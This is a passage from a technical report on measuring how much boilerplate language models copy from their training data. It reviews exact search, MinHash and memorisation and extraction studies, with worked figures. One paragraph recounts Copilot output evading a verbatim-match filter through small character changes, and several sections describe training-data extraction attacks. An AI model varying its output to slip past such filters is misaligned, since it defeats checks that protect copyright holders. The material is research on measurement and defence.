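Counting the sites that contain a match can't identify short boilerplate such as a copyright line. An evaluator could lower the minimum match length to 8 tokens, but many stock phrases of that length appear on more sites than any privacy notice. The site count separates notices from quotations only when the matches are long. Patterns such as "© YEAR NAME all rights reserved" work better for short strings, so it makes sense to run both kinds of search and combine the results.

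The result also depends on which string the evaluator counts. If the privacy notice in the sample ends with a shop's name, the longest match includes the name and may occur on only one site. OLMoTrace reports that most of its longest matches occur no more than ten times in the training data. Counting the sites for every 50-token window avoids this problem because some windows contain only the notice. A token then counts as boilerplate if any window containing it passes the cut-off.

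A more serious weakness is that most template text belongs to a single site, as Gibson and colleagues found. A shop's delivery notice may be on 5,000 of its own pages and nowhere else, which gives it a lower site count than the quotation in the example. Counting pages within each site separately would fix this. Lee and colleagues provide some support for this approach, as they found that the sites with the highest shares of near-duplicate pages in C4 tended to be shops with many similar products.

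Both counts need a corpus that still has its duplicates. After deduplication like Olmo 3's, a notice may appear far less often in the corpus than on the web, so a raw crawl gives more realistic numbers.

Counting the sites a passage appears on can also mistake famous texts for boilerplate. The opening of the US Declaration of Independence is on a great many sites, and so is any widely syndicated news report. No cut-off will exclude all such texts and keep all the boilerplate. Nobody appears to have tested how accurately site counts identify boilerplate, so anyone using them should read a sample of the matches on both sides of the cut-off.

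### Templates with slots

Exact search works poorly on templates in which names, dates or products change. Lee and colleagues give an example from C4 of two pages advertising holiday flights, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. The pages differ only in the departure country, month, number of flights a week, airports and destination country. Their longest identical passage is 13 words, from "2019" to "will be roughly". A search with a minimum of 50 tokens would find no match, even though a reader would immediately recognise the template.

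*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the same effect in program code. It tested how well OLMoTrace could find the source of code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name split the match in two, leaving short pieces that also appeared in many unrelated files.

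MinHash, a method for finding documents that are mostly the same, handles such changes better. It treats each document as a set of n-grams, which are five-word sequences in Lee and colleagues' version. The similarity of two documents is their Jaccard index, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in the two combined.

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, so MinHash uses random numbers to estimate the index. A hash function assigns a number to each n-gram, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Any n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents have the same smallest number only if they share that n-gram. The chance of this is exactly the Jaccard index. Lee and colleagues repeat the process with 9,000 hash functions and arrange the results in 450 groups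 of 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For documents with a Jaccard index of *s*, the probability is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*<sup>20</sup>)<sup>450</sup>

This gives a steep cut-off. A pair with an index of 0.8 has a 99.5% chance of becoming a candidate, compared with about 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6.

Lee and colleagues then check the candidates by edit similarity and accept pairs that score above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and n is the length of the longer text. Counted in words, the flight passages are 9 edits apart and the longer one has 47 words, so their similarity is 1 − 9/47, or 0.81.

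The Jaccard index of the same two passages is much lower, at 0.29, because they share only 19 of their 66 different five-word runs. One changed word can alter five runs, so a few slots filled differently in a short passage greatly reduce the index. At 0.29, MinHash would almost never select the pair. Either the full pages share more text than the paper prints, or the procedure was looser than described. Edit similarity is a better measure for short templates.

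Another drawback of MinHash for generated text is that it compares whole documents. If a 400-token sample contains a 60-token notice, its Jaccard index with a page containing only that notice is about 0.14. The evaluator would have to cut the samples and the corpus into short passages and compare those. This is practical for a few thousand samples and a modest set of known templates, but takes much more computation for a whole crawl.

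Exact search still detects some templates. Lee and colleagues found that 77% of the C4 documents they had removed as near-duplicates also contained at least one exact match of 50 tokens. Slots therefore make exact search miss perhaps a quarter of the templated pages in that corpus completely. In the rest, it may find only part of the repeated text.

A newer approach allows for changes in wording within the corpus search itself. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and finds matches even when words have been substituted, inserted or deleted. It represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, and gives higher scores to passages whose words closely resemble those of the query. For instance, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62.

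This should help when a slot changes from "Canada" to "USA". It may help much less with surnames or airport codes, because one very dissimilar word lowers the score of the whole passage. Yoneda and colleagues tested the program on tasks such as finding leaked test questions and paraphrases, not on web templates. The corpus, FineWeb-Edu, is also poorly suited to finding boilerplate, because its makers selected pages for educational value.

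### Searching an incomplete corpus

The developers of most commercial models do not publish their training data, so outside researchers have to search a proxy corpus. The model may have copied a passage from a page that the proxy lacks, so the overlap rate is best read as a lower bound on how much the model copied.

A proxy is more likely to miss text that appears on fewer sites. Suppose the proxy contains a random 1% of all websites. The chance of missing a notice that appears on 3,000 sites is 0.99<sup>3000</sup>, which is less than one in a trillion. The chance is 96% for a quotation on four sites and 99% for a menu on a single site. A proxy should therefore detect widely shared notices fairly well but miss most menus and footers that are specific to one site.

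The makers of real corpora try hardest to remove boilerplate, so the text missing from these corpora is not a random sample. Even the Common Crawl releases in infini-gram mini have gone through Resiliparse, an extractor that removes much of the boilerplate. But Resiliparse left in more of it than Trafilatura in Foley's test, so this index is probably better for detecting boilerplate than a carefully cleaned one. Nobody seems to have measured how much boilerplate a proxy search misses.

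A match in a proxy doesn't prove that the model trained on the page, which is a problem for a study of memorisation. It matters less for boilerplate, because a notice on 3,000 sites is boilerplate wherever the model learned it. However, crawls from 2025 also contain text that people generated with chat models and posted online, so a phrase may appear in the crawl because such a model often writes it. These matches can raise the overlap rate, so the rate is not strictly a lower bound for recent crawls.

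### Near copies

Even with the complete training data, exact matching misses text that a model has changed slightly. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) show this in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests program code. Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. Given part of a standard GPL licence notice, it continued the notice with "AS" and "OR" in capitals and "redistribute" without its final "e", and these errors were enough to get the text past the filter.

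Lower-casing would correct the capitals but not the missing letter, and the evaluator would have to lower-case both the corpus and the samples. Infini-gram mini indexes text exactly as written, so an evaluator who wants to ignore capitals and spacing has to build a new index.

Ippolito and colleagues estimated how common near copies are by giving models the openings of passages from their training data and comparing the continuations with the originals. They counted a passage as memorised if the continuation had a BLEU score above 0.75, rather than requiring an exact match. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most extreme case, this doubled the share of passages that counted as memorised. The models generated text without any filter that might have encouraged them to vary the wording.

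The factor of two can't be used to correct boilerplate rates. Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure may overcount or undercount copies, since they chose the 0.75 threshold by looking at examples and human readers might not see every match as a copy. The prompts also came directly from the training data, so unprompted samples could contain more or fewer near copies.

### Text that the search finds nowhere

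A model can also produce a passage word for word when an exact search of its training data doesn't find it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text from the training data and retraining the model. They first trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They then took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model the first 25, and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model completed 151,598 of these sequences.

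Next, they deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The weakest filter removed only exact copies of the 50-token sequences. Stronger filters removed every 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with any of the sequences.

| Shared run that led to deletion | Training data kept | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
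| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

After the weakest deletion, a search of the new model's training data would find none of these 50-token sequences, but the model still completed two fifths of them. This share was stable across five separate training runs, ranging from 39.6% to 43.6%. Which sequences the model completed depended partly on chance, and only 22.6% were completed in all five runs.

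Templates explain much of this. One deleted sequence was an invitation to order a custom essay on a particular topic, from a site that sells essays. The same invitation remained in the training data for other topics, including cybercrime and Lady Macbeth. The new model could learn the fixed wording from those pages and copy the topic from the prompt. Liu and colleagues print 20 randomly chosen sequences that the new model still completed after exact deletion, and about 16 of them appear to come from site templates. These include citation blocks from a study-guide site and family-crest pages that differ only in the surname.

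A sample of 20 is small, and the result of 16 out of 20 probably overstates the share of templates in what models write. All the sequences came from the beginnings of documents, where titles and menus are common. They were also selected for having survived deletion, which favours text with many near copies. The experiment used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

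Because the strongest deletion searched for shared runs of only five tokens, it removed 31% of the training data, most of which probably had little to do with the original sequences. Even so, the new model completed 1.1% of those sequences. These were mainly predictable series, such as multiplication tables and lists of dates, but they also included the A to Z rows of letters that glossaries and name directories use as menus. A model can continue the alphabet without having seen such a menu, so an evaluator who wants to count these menus needs a pattern that matches them.

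## How much of the text extracted in memorisation studies is boilerplate?

Some of the training text that memorisation researchers recover from language models is boilerplate. In an early study of GPT-2, legal notices, promotional content and web forms made up at most 18% of the recovered samples. The researchers selected these samples from a much larger set, so the figure doesn't show how often GPT-2 writes boilerplate. Later studies give rates for memorised text of all kinds, and these rates set an upper limit on the amount of long, exactly copied boilerplate. Two papers from 2025 suggest that boilerplate and other common text inflate some memorisation figures.

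### Extracting text from GPT-2

GPT-2 is a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, after stripping out the HTML and removing duplicate documents. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated three sets of 200,000 samples from it, each sample 256 tokens long:

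- For the unprompted set, they gave the model only a start-of-text token and sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step.
- For the temperature set, they began the same way but lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, which made the openings more varied.
- For the web-prompted set, they started each sample with 5 to 10 tokens of text from Common Crawl.

The researchers could not check 600,000 samples by hand, so they ranked each set in six ways to bring likely copies to the top. The simplest ranking used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text and tends to be low for text the model has memorised. Two others compared GPT-2's perplexity with those of smaller GPT-2 models. A fourth compared it with how far the file compression program zlib could shrink the text, and a fifth compared the perplexity before and after putting the text in lower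 case. The sixth used only the perplexity of the most predictable 50-token stretch of each sample.

The three sets and six rankings gave 18 lists. From the top 1,000 samples in each list, the researchers picked 100, half of them from the top 250. They searched for passages from these 1,800 candidates on Google, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. In total, 604 different samples contained memorised text.

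### What the categories contain

The researchers then sorted the 604 samples by subject. Three of their categories consist largely of text that could be boilerplate:

| Category | Samples | Share of the 604 | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, terms of use and copyright notices | 54 | 8.9% | Software licences, website terms, copyright lines for code and books |
| Promotional content | 45 | 7.5% | Descriptions of products and subscriptions |
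| Web forms | 11 | 1.8% | Menu items, site instructions, requests for an email address |

A sample could belong to more than one category, so the three categories together contain between 54 samples (8.9%), if they overlap completely, and 110 (18.2%), if they don't overlap at all.

The true share of boilerplate could lie outside this range. Some of the promotional samples advertise books, beauty products or software, and these descriptions may well be the main text of their pages rather than boilerplate. But some boilerplate is in categories whose names don't suggest it. For example, half of the 32 samples with contact details contained business contact details, which often appear in footers.

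The largest category, with 109 samples, is US and international news. Many of these came from the American news site thehill.com, and most of those followed the same template. They began with two words run together, such as "TrumpJesuit", followed by a list of headlines separated by vertical bars and ending with "MORE". The word "ADVERTISEMENT" also appeared somewhere in the sample. This looks like a box of links to other stories that lost a space when the page was converted to plain text.

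Carlini and colleagues do not say exactly how many of the news samples followed this template. Counting all 109 as boilerplate would raise the upper estimate to 36.3%, which is certainly too high because the category also includes copies of ordinary articles.

The appendix breaks the categories down by sampling method and gives different totals. It lists 28 licence samples in the unprompted set, 24 in the temperature set and 36 in the web-prompted set, for a total of 88, compared with 54 in the main table. Overlap between the sets can't explain the difference, because the totals for the three sets add up to exactly 604.

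The appendix most likely counts a sample once for each ranking that selected it. The 18 rankings produced 734 hits but only 604 different samples. If so, licence samples appeared in 1.6 rankings on average and other samples in about 1.2. The main table's 54 would then be the correct number of different licence samples, while the appendix's 88 would count some of them more than once.

### Why these shares are not rates

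Removing duplicates had a large effect on the boilerplate count. In a first trial, the researchers generated 200,000 unprompted samples from GPT-2 and found that several hundred, roughly 0.1% to 0.5% of the total, were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video streaming site. They say that texts like this occur thousands of times in the training data, which suggests that the site displayed its guidelines on many pages.

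When choosing the final candidates, they discarded any sample that shared at least half of its three-word sequences with one they already had. Several hundred copies of the guidelines would then count as one entry in the category table, or a few if the samples contained different parts of the text. Removing duplicates makes sense in a study of what a model has memorised, but a document rate has to count every copy.

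The Vaughn Live figure is a better guide to free generation than any share in the category table, although it comes from one old model and one text. The sampling method probably raised the figure, because the researchers note that limiting each step to the 40 most likely tokens makes the model repeatedly produce the same or similar samples.

The choice of ranking can also double the share of licences among the hits without any change in what the model writes. The researchers wanted to avoid "trivial" memorisation, such as counting from 1 to 100, so most of their rankings compare GPT-2 with something else that can predict common text. If a smaller model also predicts a licence well, the licence moves down the list. In the appendix, licences make up 31 of 172 hits (18%) for the zlib ranking but only 12 of 141 (8.5%) for the comparison with the smallest GPT-2.

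Carlini and colleagues give 0.1% (604 of 600,000) as a very loose lower bound on the share of samples that contained memorised text. The same calculation for the three categories in the table gives at most 0.018% (110 of 600,000). There are more than 110 copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines alone, so such a bound can be far below the real rate.

The table also counts samples rather than tokens, so it can't give a token rate. Very short boilerplate, such as "All rights reserved", is probably missing because the researchers accepted a sample only if it contained a non-trivial passage that they could find word for word on Google.

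To measure a rate, researchers have to analyse samples that nobody has ranked, as Lee and colleagues did with unprompted output.

### Memorisation rates for open models

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) generated a billion tokens from each of nine base models with public training data. They checked all of this output automatically, so they did not need to rank it, and counted text as memorised if it contained a run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the model's training data.

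| Model | Parameters | Share of tokens memorised | Different 50-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 1.4 billion | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 6.9 billion | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |
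| RedPajama-INCITE | 3 billion | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |

These rates cover all memorised text, so each is an upper limit on how much long boilerplate the model copied word for word. In this test, for example, such boilerplate made up at most 0.16% of the smallest GPT-Neo model's tokens and 1.44% of the larger RedPajama model's.

The 18.2% from the GPT-2 study is a share of hand-picked samples with the duplicates removed, and nothing suggests that the same share applies to all memorised tokens. Multiplying the rates above by 18.2% would give boilerplate rates of about 0.03% to 0.26% of tokens, but the true rates could easily be much higher, since models repeat boilerplate often, or much lower.

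The ceilings also do not apply to short footers or to templates with frequently changing names, because a 50-token minimum misses them. Nasr and colleagues chose the same minimum as Lee and colleagues after finding that, apart from direct quotations, recent news articles had no overlap longer than 25 tokens with older web text. They also required matches to have high entropy, to exclude repetitive text such as long runs of spaces and lists of numbers. This may also have excluded a menu that repeated in a loop.

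Each sample started from a prompt of five consecutive tokens from Wikipedia, which may have steered the models towards encyclopaedic text and away from the shop and listing pages where templates are most common.

For each size of Pythia, the model trained on deduplicated data had a slightly higher rate than the ordinary one. We can infer little about boilerplate from this, because removing duplicate documents leaves most footers in place.

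A model could reach a high rate by repeating one passage thousands of times. Nasr and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much different training text an attacker could recover, so they also counted distinct sequences, shown in the last column of the table. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had a slightly lower rate than the 2.7-billion-parameter model but produced a third more distinct sequences. The rate is more useful for measuring boilerplate, because a footer takes up space in the output every time the model writes it.

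Nasr and colleagues also extracted training text from ChatGPT, so training a model for conversation does not erase everything it has memorised.

### Licences that models of every size can finish

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave models the openings of passages from the training data and checked whether the most likely next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. This shows which passages a model can finish, but a model that can finish a cookie notice may rarely generate one without being given its opening.

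The paper includes six passages that GPT-Neo models of all four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, finished correctly. Three are boilerplate as this report defines it: an Apache licence notice, a GPL licence notice and a website's cookie notice. The other three are the opening commands of a LaTeX document and two pieces of routine code, which are boilerplate only in the programmer's sense.

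The researchers selected examples they found interesting, so three out of six is not an estimate of the share. They say that most of the passages every model could finish were unusual text, such as code, or heavily duplicated text, such as open source licences.

In the paper, the smallest model finished 4,812 passages. The larger models failed on 328, 295 and 293 of these, so all four models finished between 3,896 and 4,484. That is 26% to 30% of the 14,792 passages that the largest model finished. Even a very small model could therefore reproduce over a quarter of the largest model's "memorised" passages. The share would probably differ in a random sample of the training data, because the researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages in their main test set.

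Repetition is the main reason to expect boilerplate in extracted text. Carlini and colleagues found that the more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely a model was to finish it. Deduplication didn't fully remove this effect. A model trained on a deduplicated version of C4 finished 1.2% of the passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original, compared with 3.6% for a model trained on the original. Deduplication didn't help with passages that had more than about 100 copies. The researchers suspect it missed some copies, which is likely with templates whose names or dates change from page to page.

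Exact matching misses near copies of licences here too. All four models continued a standard liability disclaimer with the right words, but only the smallest put the asterisk that starts a new comment line in the same place as the original, so the other three counted as failures. Many passages that occurred thousands of times in the training data also counted as failures because a few unimportant characters differed.

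### Copyright notices in books that the models had never seen

A check in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence that boilerplate can distort memorisation results. The researchers tested 14 models on 200 books, moving a 100-token window through each book in steps of 10 characters. At each position, they calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would write the next 50 exactly when sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 1.

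They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. That may sound low, but it requires an average probability of about 87% for each of the 50 tokens, because the probabilities are multiplied together:

0.87<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.001

The researchers tested the method on four books published in 2025, after training had ended for all 14 models, to see whether it would report copying where none was possible. Some passages still passed the threshold. In *Great Big Beautiful Life* and *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, these were only boilerplate, such as the copyright notice. In *The Emperor of Gladness*, a Bible verse passed. In *Careless People*, the passages included a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* and statements by Mark Zuckerberg that had appeared in many news reports.

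The boilerplate was far easier to extract than the rest of the book. Cooper and colleagues tested about 62,000 windows in *Great Big Beautiful Life* on the largest Llama 3.1 model they used. Even with up to 800 tokens of preceding text, no passage outside the copyright notice reached a trillionth of the threshold.

The models had learned the standard wording of these notices from other books, since they could not have learned it from these ones. A high probability for a copyright notice is therefore no evidence that a particular book was in the training data, even if the same probability for a page of the story would be strong evidence.

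In a related check, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4 on *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The book was already in circulation when Phi 4 was trained, but the model's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. The passages that passed the extraction test were the copyright notice, quotations from Malcolm X, the Bible and Barack Obama, and a list of page numbers left over from converting the e-book to plain text. The list counts as boilerplate, like the copyright notice, because it was not written for the book's readers.

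Boilerplate matters more when a model has memorised little of the book. With the largest Llama 3.1 model and a stricter threshold of 1%, the extracted passages covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* but only 0.38% of the novel *Sandman Slim*. A 1,500-character copyright notice would make up 0.3% of a 500,000-character book. It would hardly change the Harry Potter result, but it could account for most of the text extracted from a book that the model has barely memorised.

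The same approach could help find boilerplate. In a web page written after a model's training, a long passage that the model predicts almost perfectly is likely to be template text, a quotation or a predictable series such as a list of numbers. People would still have to separate these by hand, but with far less text to read.

### Memorised or common?

It may be misleading to say that a model has memorised a passage if it can complete the passage only because similar text is common. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter definition, contextual memorisation, which compares how well a model predicts a passage after training on it with how well the model could have predicted it from the rest of the data.

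Let *L*<sub>in</sub> be the model's loss on the passage after training on it, where a lower loss means a better prediction. Let *L*<sub>out</sub> be the lowest loss that the model reaches at any point when trained without the passage. If *L*<sub>in</sub> is lower than *L*<sub>out</sub>, the memorisation score is:

(*L*<sub>out</sub> − *L*<sub>in</sub>) / *L*<sub>out</sub>

Otherwise the score is zero. A private letter might have a loss of 0.10 with training and 2.00 without, which gives a score of 0.95. A cookie notice might also have a loss of 0.10 with training, but only 0.12 without it because thousands of similar notices remain in the data, so its score would be 0.17. The two would appear equally memorised in a test that measured only how well the model reproduces each text.

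Measuring *L*<sub>out</sub> directly means training a new model for every passage, which is impractical for large models. Ghosh and colleagues instead used OLMo-1B, a model trained on a different corpus called Dolma, as a stand-in. They tested it on 10,000 strings chosen at random from those that earlier researchers had classified as memorised by a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

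OLMo-1B reproduced 52.39% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and in 38.52% of cases it matched or beat Pythia. The examples in the paper include a Mozilla licence notice, repeated "lorem ipsum" placeholder text, a passage from the Bible and long numbered lists. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that such strings are predictable from context rather than specifically memorised.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because different corpora can contain the same text. One example, on which OLMo-1B scored 100%, is a line of HTML that loads a widely used script and includes a security checksum, a 64-character code that looks random. A model can't work out a checksum from general knowledge of HTML, so OLMo-1B had almost certainly seen the same line in Dolma. The test seems to identify text that is common on the web, whether a model predicts it from general patterns or has memorised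 it from another copy. The experiment by Liu and colleagues, who deleted passages and retrained the model, separates these explanations better, although near-copies remained in their data too.

Carlini and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022, using GPT-2 as the model with different training data. GPT-2 correctly finished about 6% of the passages in their main test set, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. If GPT-Neo finished every passage that GPT-2 did, then GPT-2 also finished about 15% of the passages GPT-Neo completed. This share is much lower than those for OLMo-1B, partly because the test set was different and GPT-2 had to get all 50 tokens right.

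None of these shares is an estimate of boilerplate. They include Bible verses, code and numbered lists, which belong to the main text of a page or file. They also leave out templates from a single site if only one of the two corpora contains that site.

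## How often do base models emit boilerplate when nothing prompts them?

Nobody appears to have counted the boilerplate in unprompted samples from a base model, so the closest figures are again for text that matches the training data. In a 2021 experiment, just under 2% of a model's tokens were in copied passages of 50 tokens or more, and most of these passages seem to have come from advertisements. In 2026, researchers found passages of that length in 18% of one newer model's samples and 41% of another's, but much of that text was program code. The two studies used different units and sampling settings, and both greatly affect the results.

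### Copying by models trained on C4

Lee and colleagues trained three base models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on C4 as published, one on a version without near-duplicate pages, and one on a version that kept only one copy of any repeated string of 50 tokens or more. They generated 100,000 unprompted samples of up to 512 tokens from each model, drawing every token from the 50 most likely. They counted a token as memorised if it was part of a match of at least 50 tokens with the training data.

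| Training data | Memorised tokens after one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| C4 without near-duplicate pages | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| C4 without repeated strings | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass, the models trained on deduplicated data copied 90% to 93% less than the first model. After two passes, the difference was 83% to 89%, because their copying rates had risen while the first model's had fallen. Lee and colleagues seem to have trained only one model of this size on each dataset, so the changes between passes may be partly due to chance.

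The researchers searched the original C4 for the first model. For the other two, the paper mentions only "the training data", which could mean the original C4 or the deduplicated version that each model had learned from. The difference could matter for the model trained without near-duplicate pages, because a search of only its own data would not count a template filled with the details of a deleted page as a match.

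Giving the models an opening changed the rate even more than deduplication did. Lee and colleagues took the first 32 tokens of various pages and let the models continue them. These are the results after one pass:

| Source of the opening | C4 | Without near-duplicate pages | Without repeated strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training page with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Unique training page | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
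| Test page with a duplicate in the training data | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Unique test page | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

Copying depended far more on whether the page had duplicates than on whether the model had trained on that particular page. The first model copied 16.27% of its tokens when continuing test pages with a duplicate in the training data, compared with 0.42% for unique pages it had trained on.

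### How much of the copied text was boilerplate?

At most 1.93% of the first model's tokens belonged to long, exactly copied boilerplate. Comparison with the deduplicated models suggests that about 1.7 to 1.8 percentage points of that 1.93% came from passages that appeared more than once in C4. Not all repeated text is boilerplate, so the boilerplate rate was probably lower.

Lee and colleagues print eight of the copied passages and say that most memorised text seemed to come from advertisements. One passage, which invites customers to phone a contractor, occurs 5,497 times in C4. A description of lakeside holiday lodges occurs 571 times, and a passage about rent-to-own homes occurs 51 times. The other five occur between one and six times. Only one of the eight, advice on tracing an Irish ancestor's home town, is clearly part of an ordinary article.

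Several of the less frequent passages look like templates. One describes power-washing services in Winfield, Illinois, and another electricians' work in an Illinois town. The power-washing passage occurs only once verbatim, but a site could use the same wording for hundreds of other towns, so a low number of exact copies doesn't show that a passage is original writing.

The eight passages are a selection, so they can't show what share of the 1.93% was boilerplate. Lee and colleagues did not sort the copied text into categories.

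The experiment also reveals little about menus, footers and cookie notices. C4's filters had already removed most of them, and a 50-token search would miss most of the rest. For example, one pair of near-duplicate pages in C4 includes an anti-spam form where visitors must "solve this simple math problem" before continuing. The model may well have learned to write such prompts, but they are too short to count as memorised.

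### Do models write less boilerplate than they read?

C4 contains far more repeated text than the first model produced. Lee and colleagues found that 7.18% of C4's tokens were part of a 50-token string that appeared elsewhere in the training set. A 61-word passage about wedding ideas appeared 61,036 times, and a notice from a site offering computer wallpapers appeared 40,340 times.

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) describes a baseline called perfect memorisation, in which a model generates every sequence as often as it appears in the training data. Sampling from such a model would be the same as drawing pages from the corpus, and about 7.18% of its tokens would belong to repeated passages. The real model's rate was at most 1.93%, or 27% of the baseline.

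This could mean that the model wrote repeated passages much less often than it had read them, but exact matching could produce the same gap. Suppose a model starts a 50-token notice as often as the notice appears in C4 and gets each token right 97.4% of the time. It will then complete the notice without an error in only 27% of cases:

0.974<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.27

A reader would recognise almost all of these notices, but a 50-token search would miss nearly three quarters of them. Errors are less likely to make the search miss longer passages, which can still contain 50 correct tokens in a row before or after a mistake.

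An exact search would also miss much of the text a model produced by filling a template's slots with new details. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats Liu and colleagues' experiment of deleting passages and retraining, using a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The original model could complete many training documents word for word, especially licences. A second model, trained without exact copies of 1,000 memorised passages, could still complete a significant fraction of them. A model that can do this can presumably also fill a template with a town or product that doesn't appear with that wording on any page.

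The prompted results provide a rough check. The first model copied 35.88% of its tokens after openings from duplicated training pages and 0.42% after openings from unique ones. If 4.3% of its unprompted samples behaved like duplicated pages and the rest like unique pages, the overall rate would be:

0.043 × 35.88% + 0.957 × 0.42% ≈ 1.9%

Lee and colleagues classified 3.04% of C4's training pages as near-duplicates. On this estimate, the model started repeated pages slightly more often than they occur in C4. The estimate is crude because an unprompted sample may differ from the continuation of a real page. The paper is also inconsistent about which deduplication method identified the duplicated pages for this test.

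An evaluator could test this directly and fairly easily by searching samples for a few distinctive words from the wedding passage and the wallpaper notice, which would also find copies with mistakes. The wedding passage appears 61,036 times among C4's 365 million pages, so a model with perfect memorisation would write it in about 17 of every 100,000 samples, and the wallpaper notice in about 11. Lee and colleagues don't report how many samples contain either passage.

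### Text from GROVER and GPT-Neo

Lee and colleagues also searched text from two models that other developers had released. GROVER-Mega writes news articles. In 25,000 outputs that its developers had published, 1.38% of the tokens matched passages of at least 50 tokens in RealNews, its training corpus of news. In about 200,000 sequences from GPT-Neo 1.3B, more than 5% of the tokens matched its training data, the Pile.

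RealNews is more repetitive than C4, with 19.4% of its tokens in repeated 50-token strings, but GROVER copied less than the model trained on C4. The repeated text also differs from C4's. Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in RealNews were the same article on several news sites, so some of the 1.38% that GROVER copied was probably syndicated news.

The GPT-Neo result is hard to reconcile with later work. Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.160% of the tokens generated by a GPT-Neo model of the same size were memorised, less than a thirtieth of the earlier figure. Both studies used the same minimum match length, but Nasr and colleagues started generations with Wikipedia text and excluded very repetitive matches, which may have lowered their figure. Lee and colleagues don't say how the GPT-Neo text was generated, so it may have been prompted.

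### Newer models with public training data

A recent study shows how strongly the opening of a sample affects copying. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three base models whose training data are public:

- Comma has 7 billion parameters and learned from the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text.
- DFM Decoder is a version of Comma that its developers trained further, using two parts of the Danish corpus Dynaword to one part of the Common Pile.
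- OLMo 3 32B learned from Dolma 3, a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens that consists mostly of web pages.

The researchers generated 10,000 samples of up to 256 tokens for each model and type of opening, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. They calculated the share of samples that contained a run of at least 50 tokens from the training corpus, leaving out passages that only repeated one phrase.

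| Model and corpus | No prompt | One common word | Everyday sentence | First 50 tokens of a training document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

Comma and OLMo 3 copied long passages more often with no prompt than when continuing a document from their own training data. Prompting with an everyday sentence reduced the copied share by a factor of about 20 for Comma and 50 for OLMo 3. So the Wikipedia openings that Nasr and colleagues used as prompts could explain much of the gap between the two GPT-Neo figures.

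Opening sentences on subjects closer to the training data led to somewhat more copying, with long matches in 1.4% to 2.8% of samples. The copied text often suited the opening. For example, a model might produce an open-access licence notice after a sentence in academic style.

The two rows for DFM Decoder show why an evaluator needs to search all of a model's training data. Without a prompt, the model mostly generated Danish text, so a search of the Common Pile alone would have missed most of the copying.

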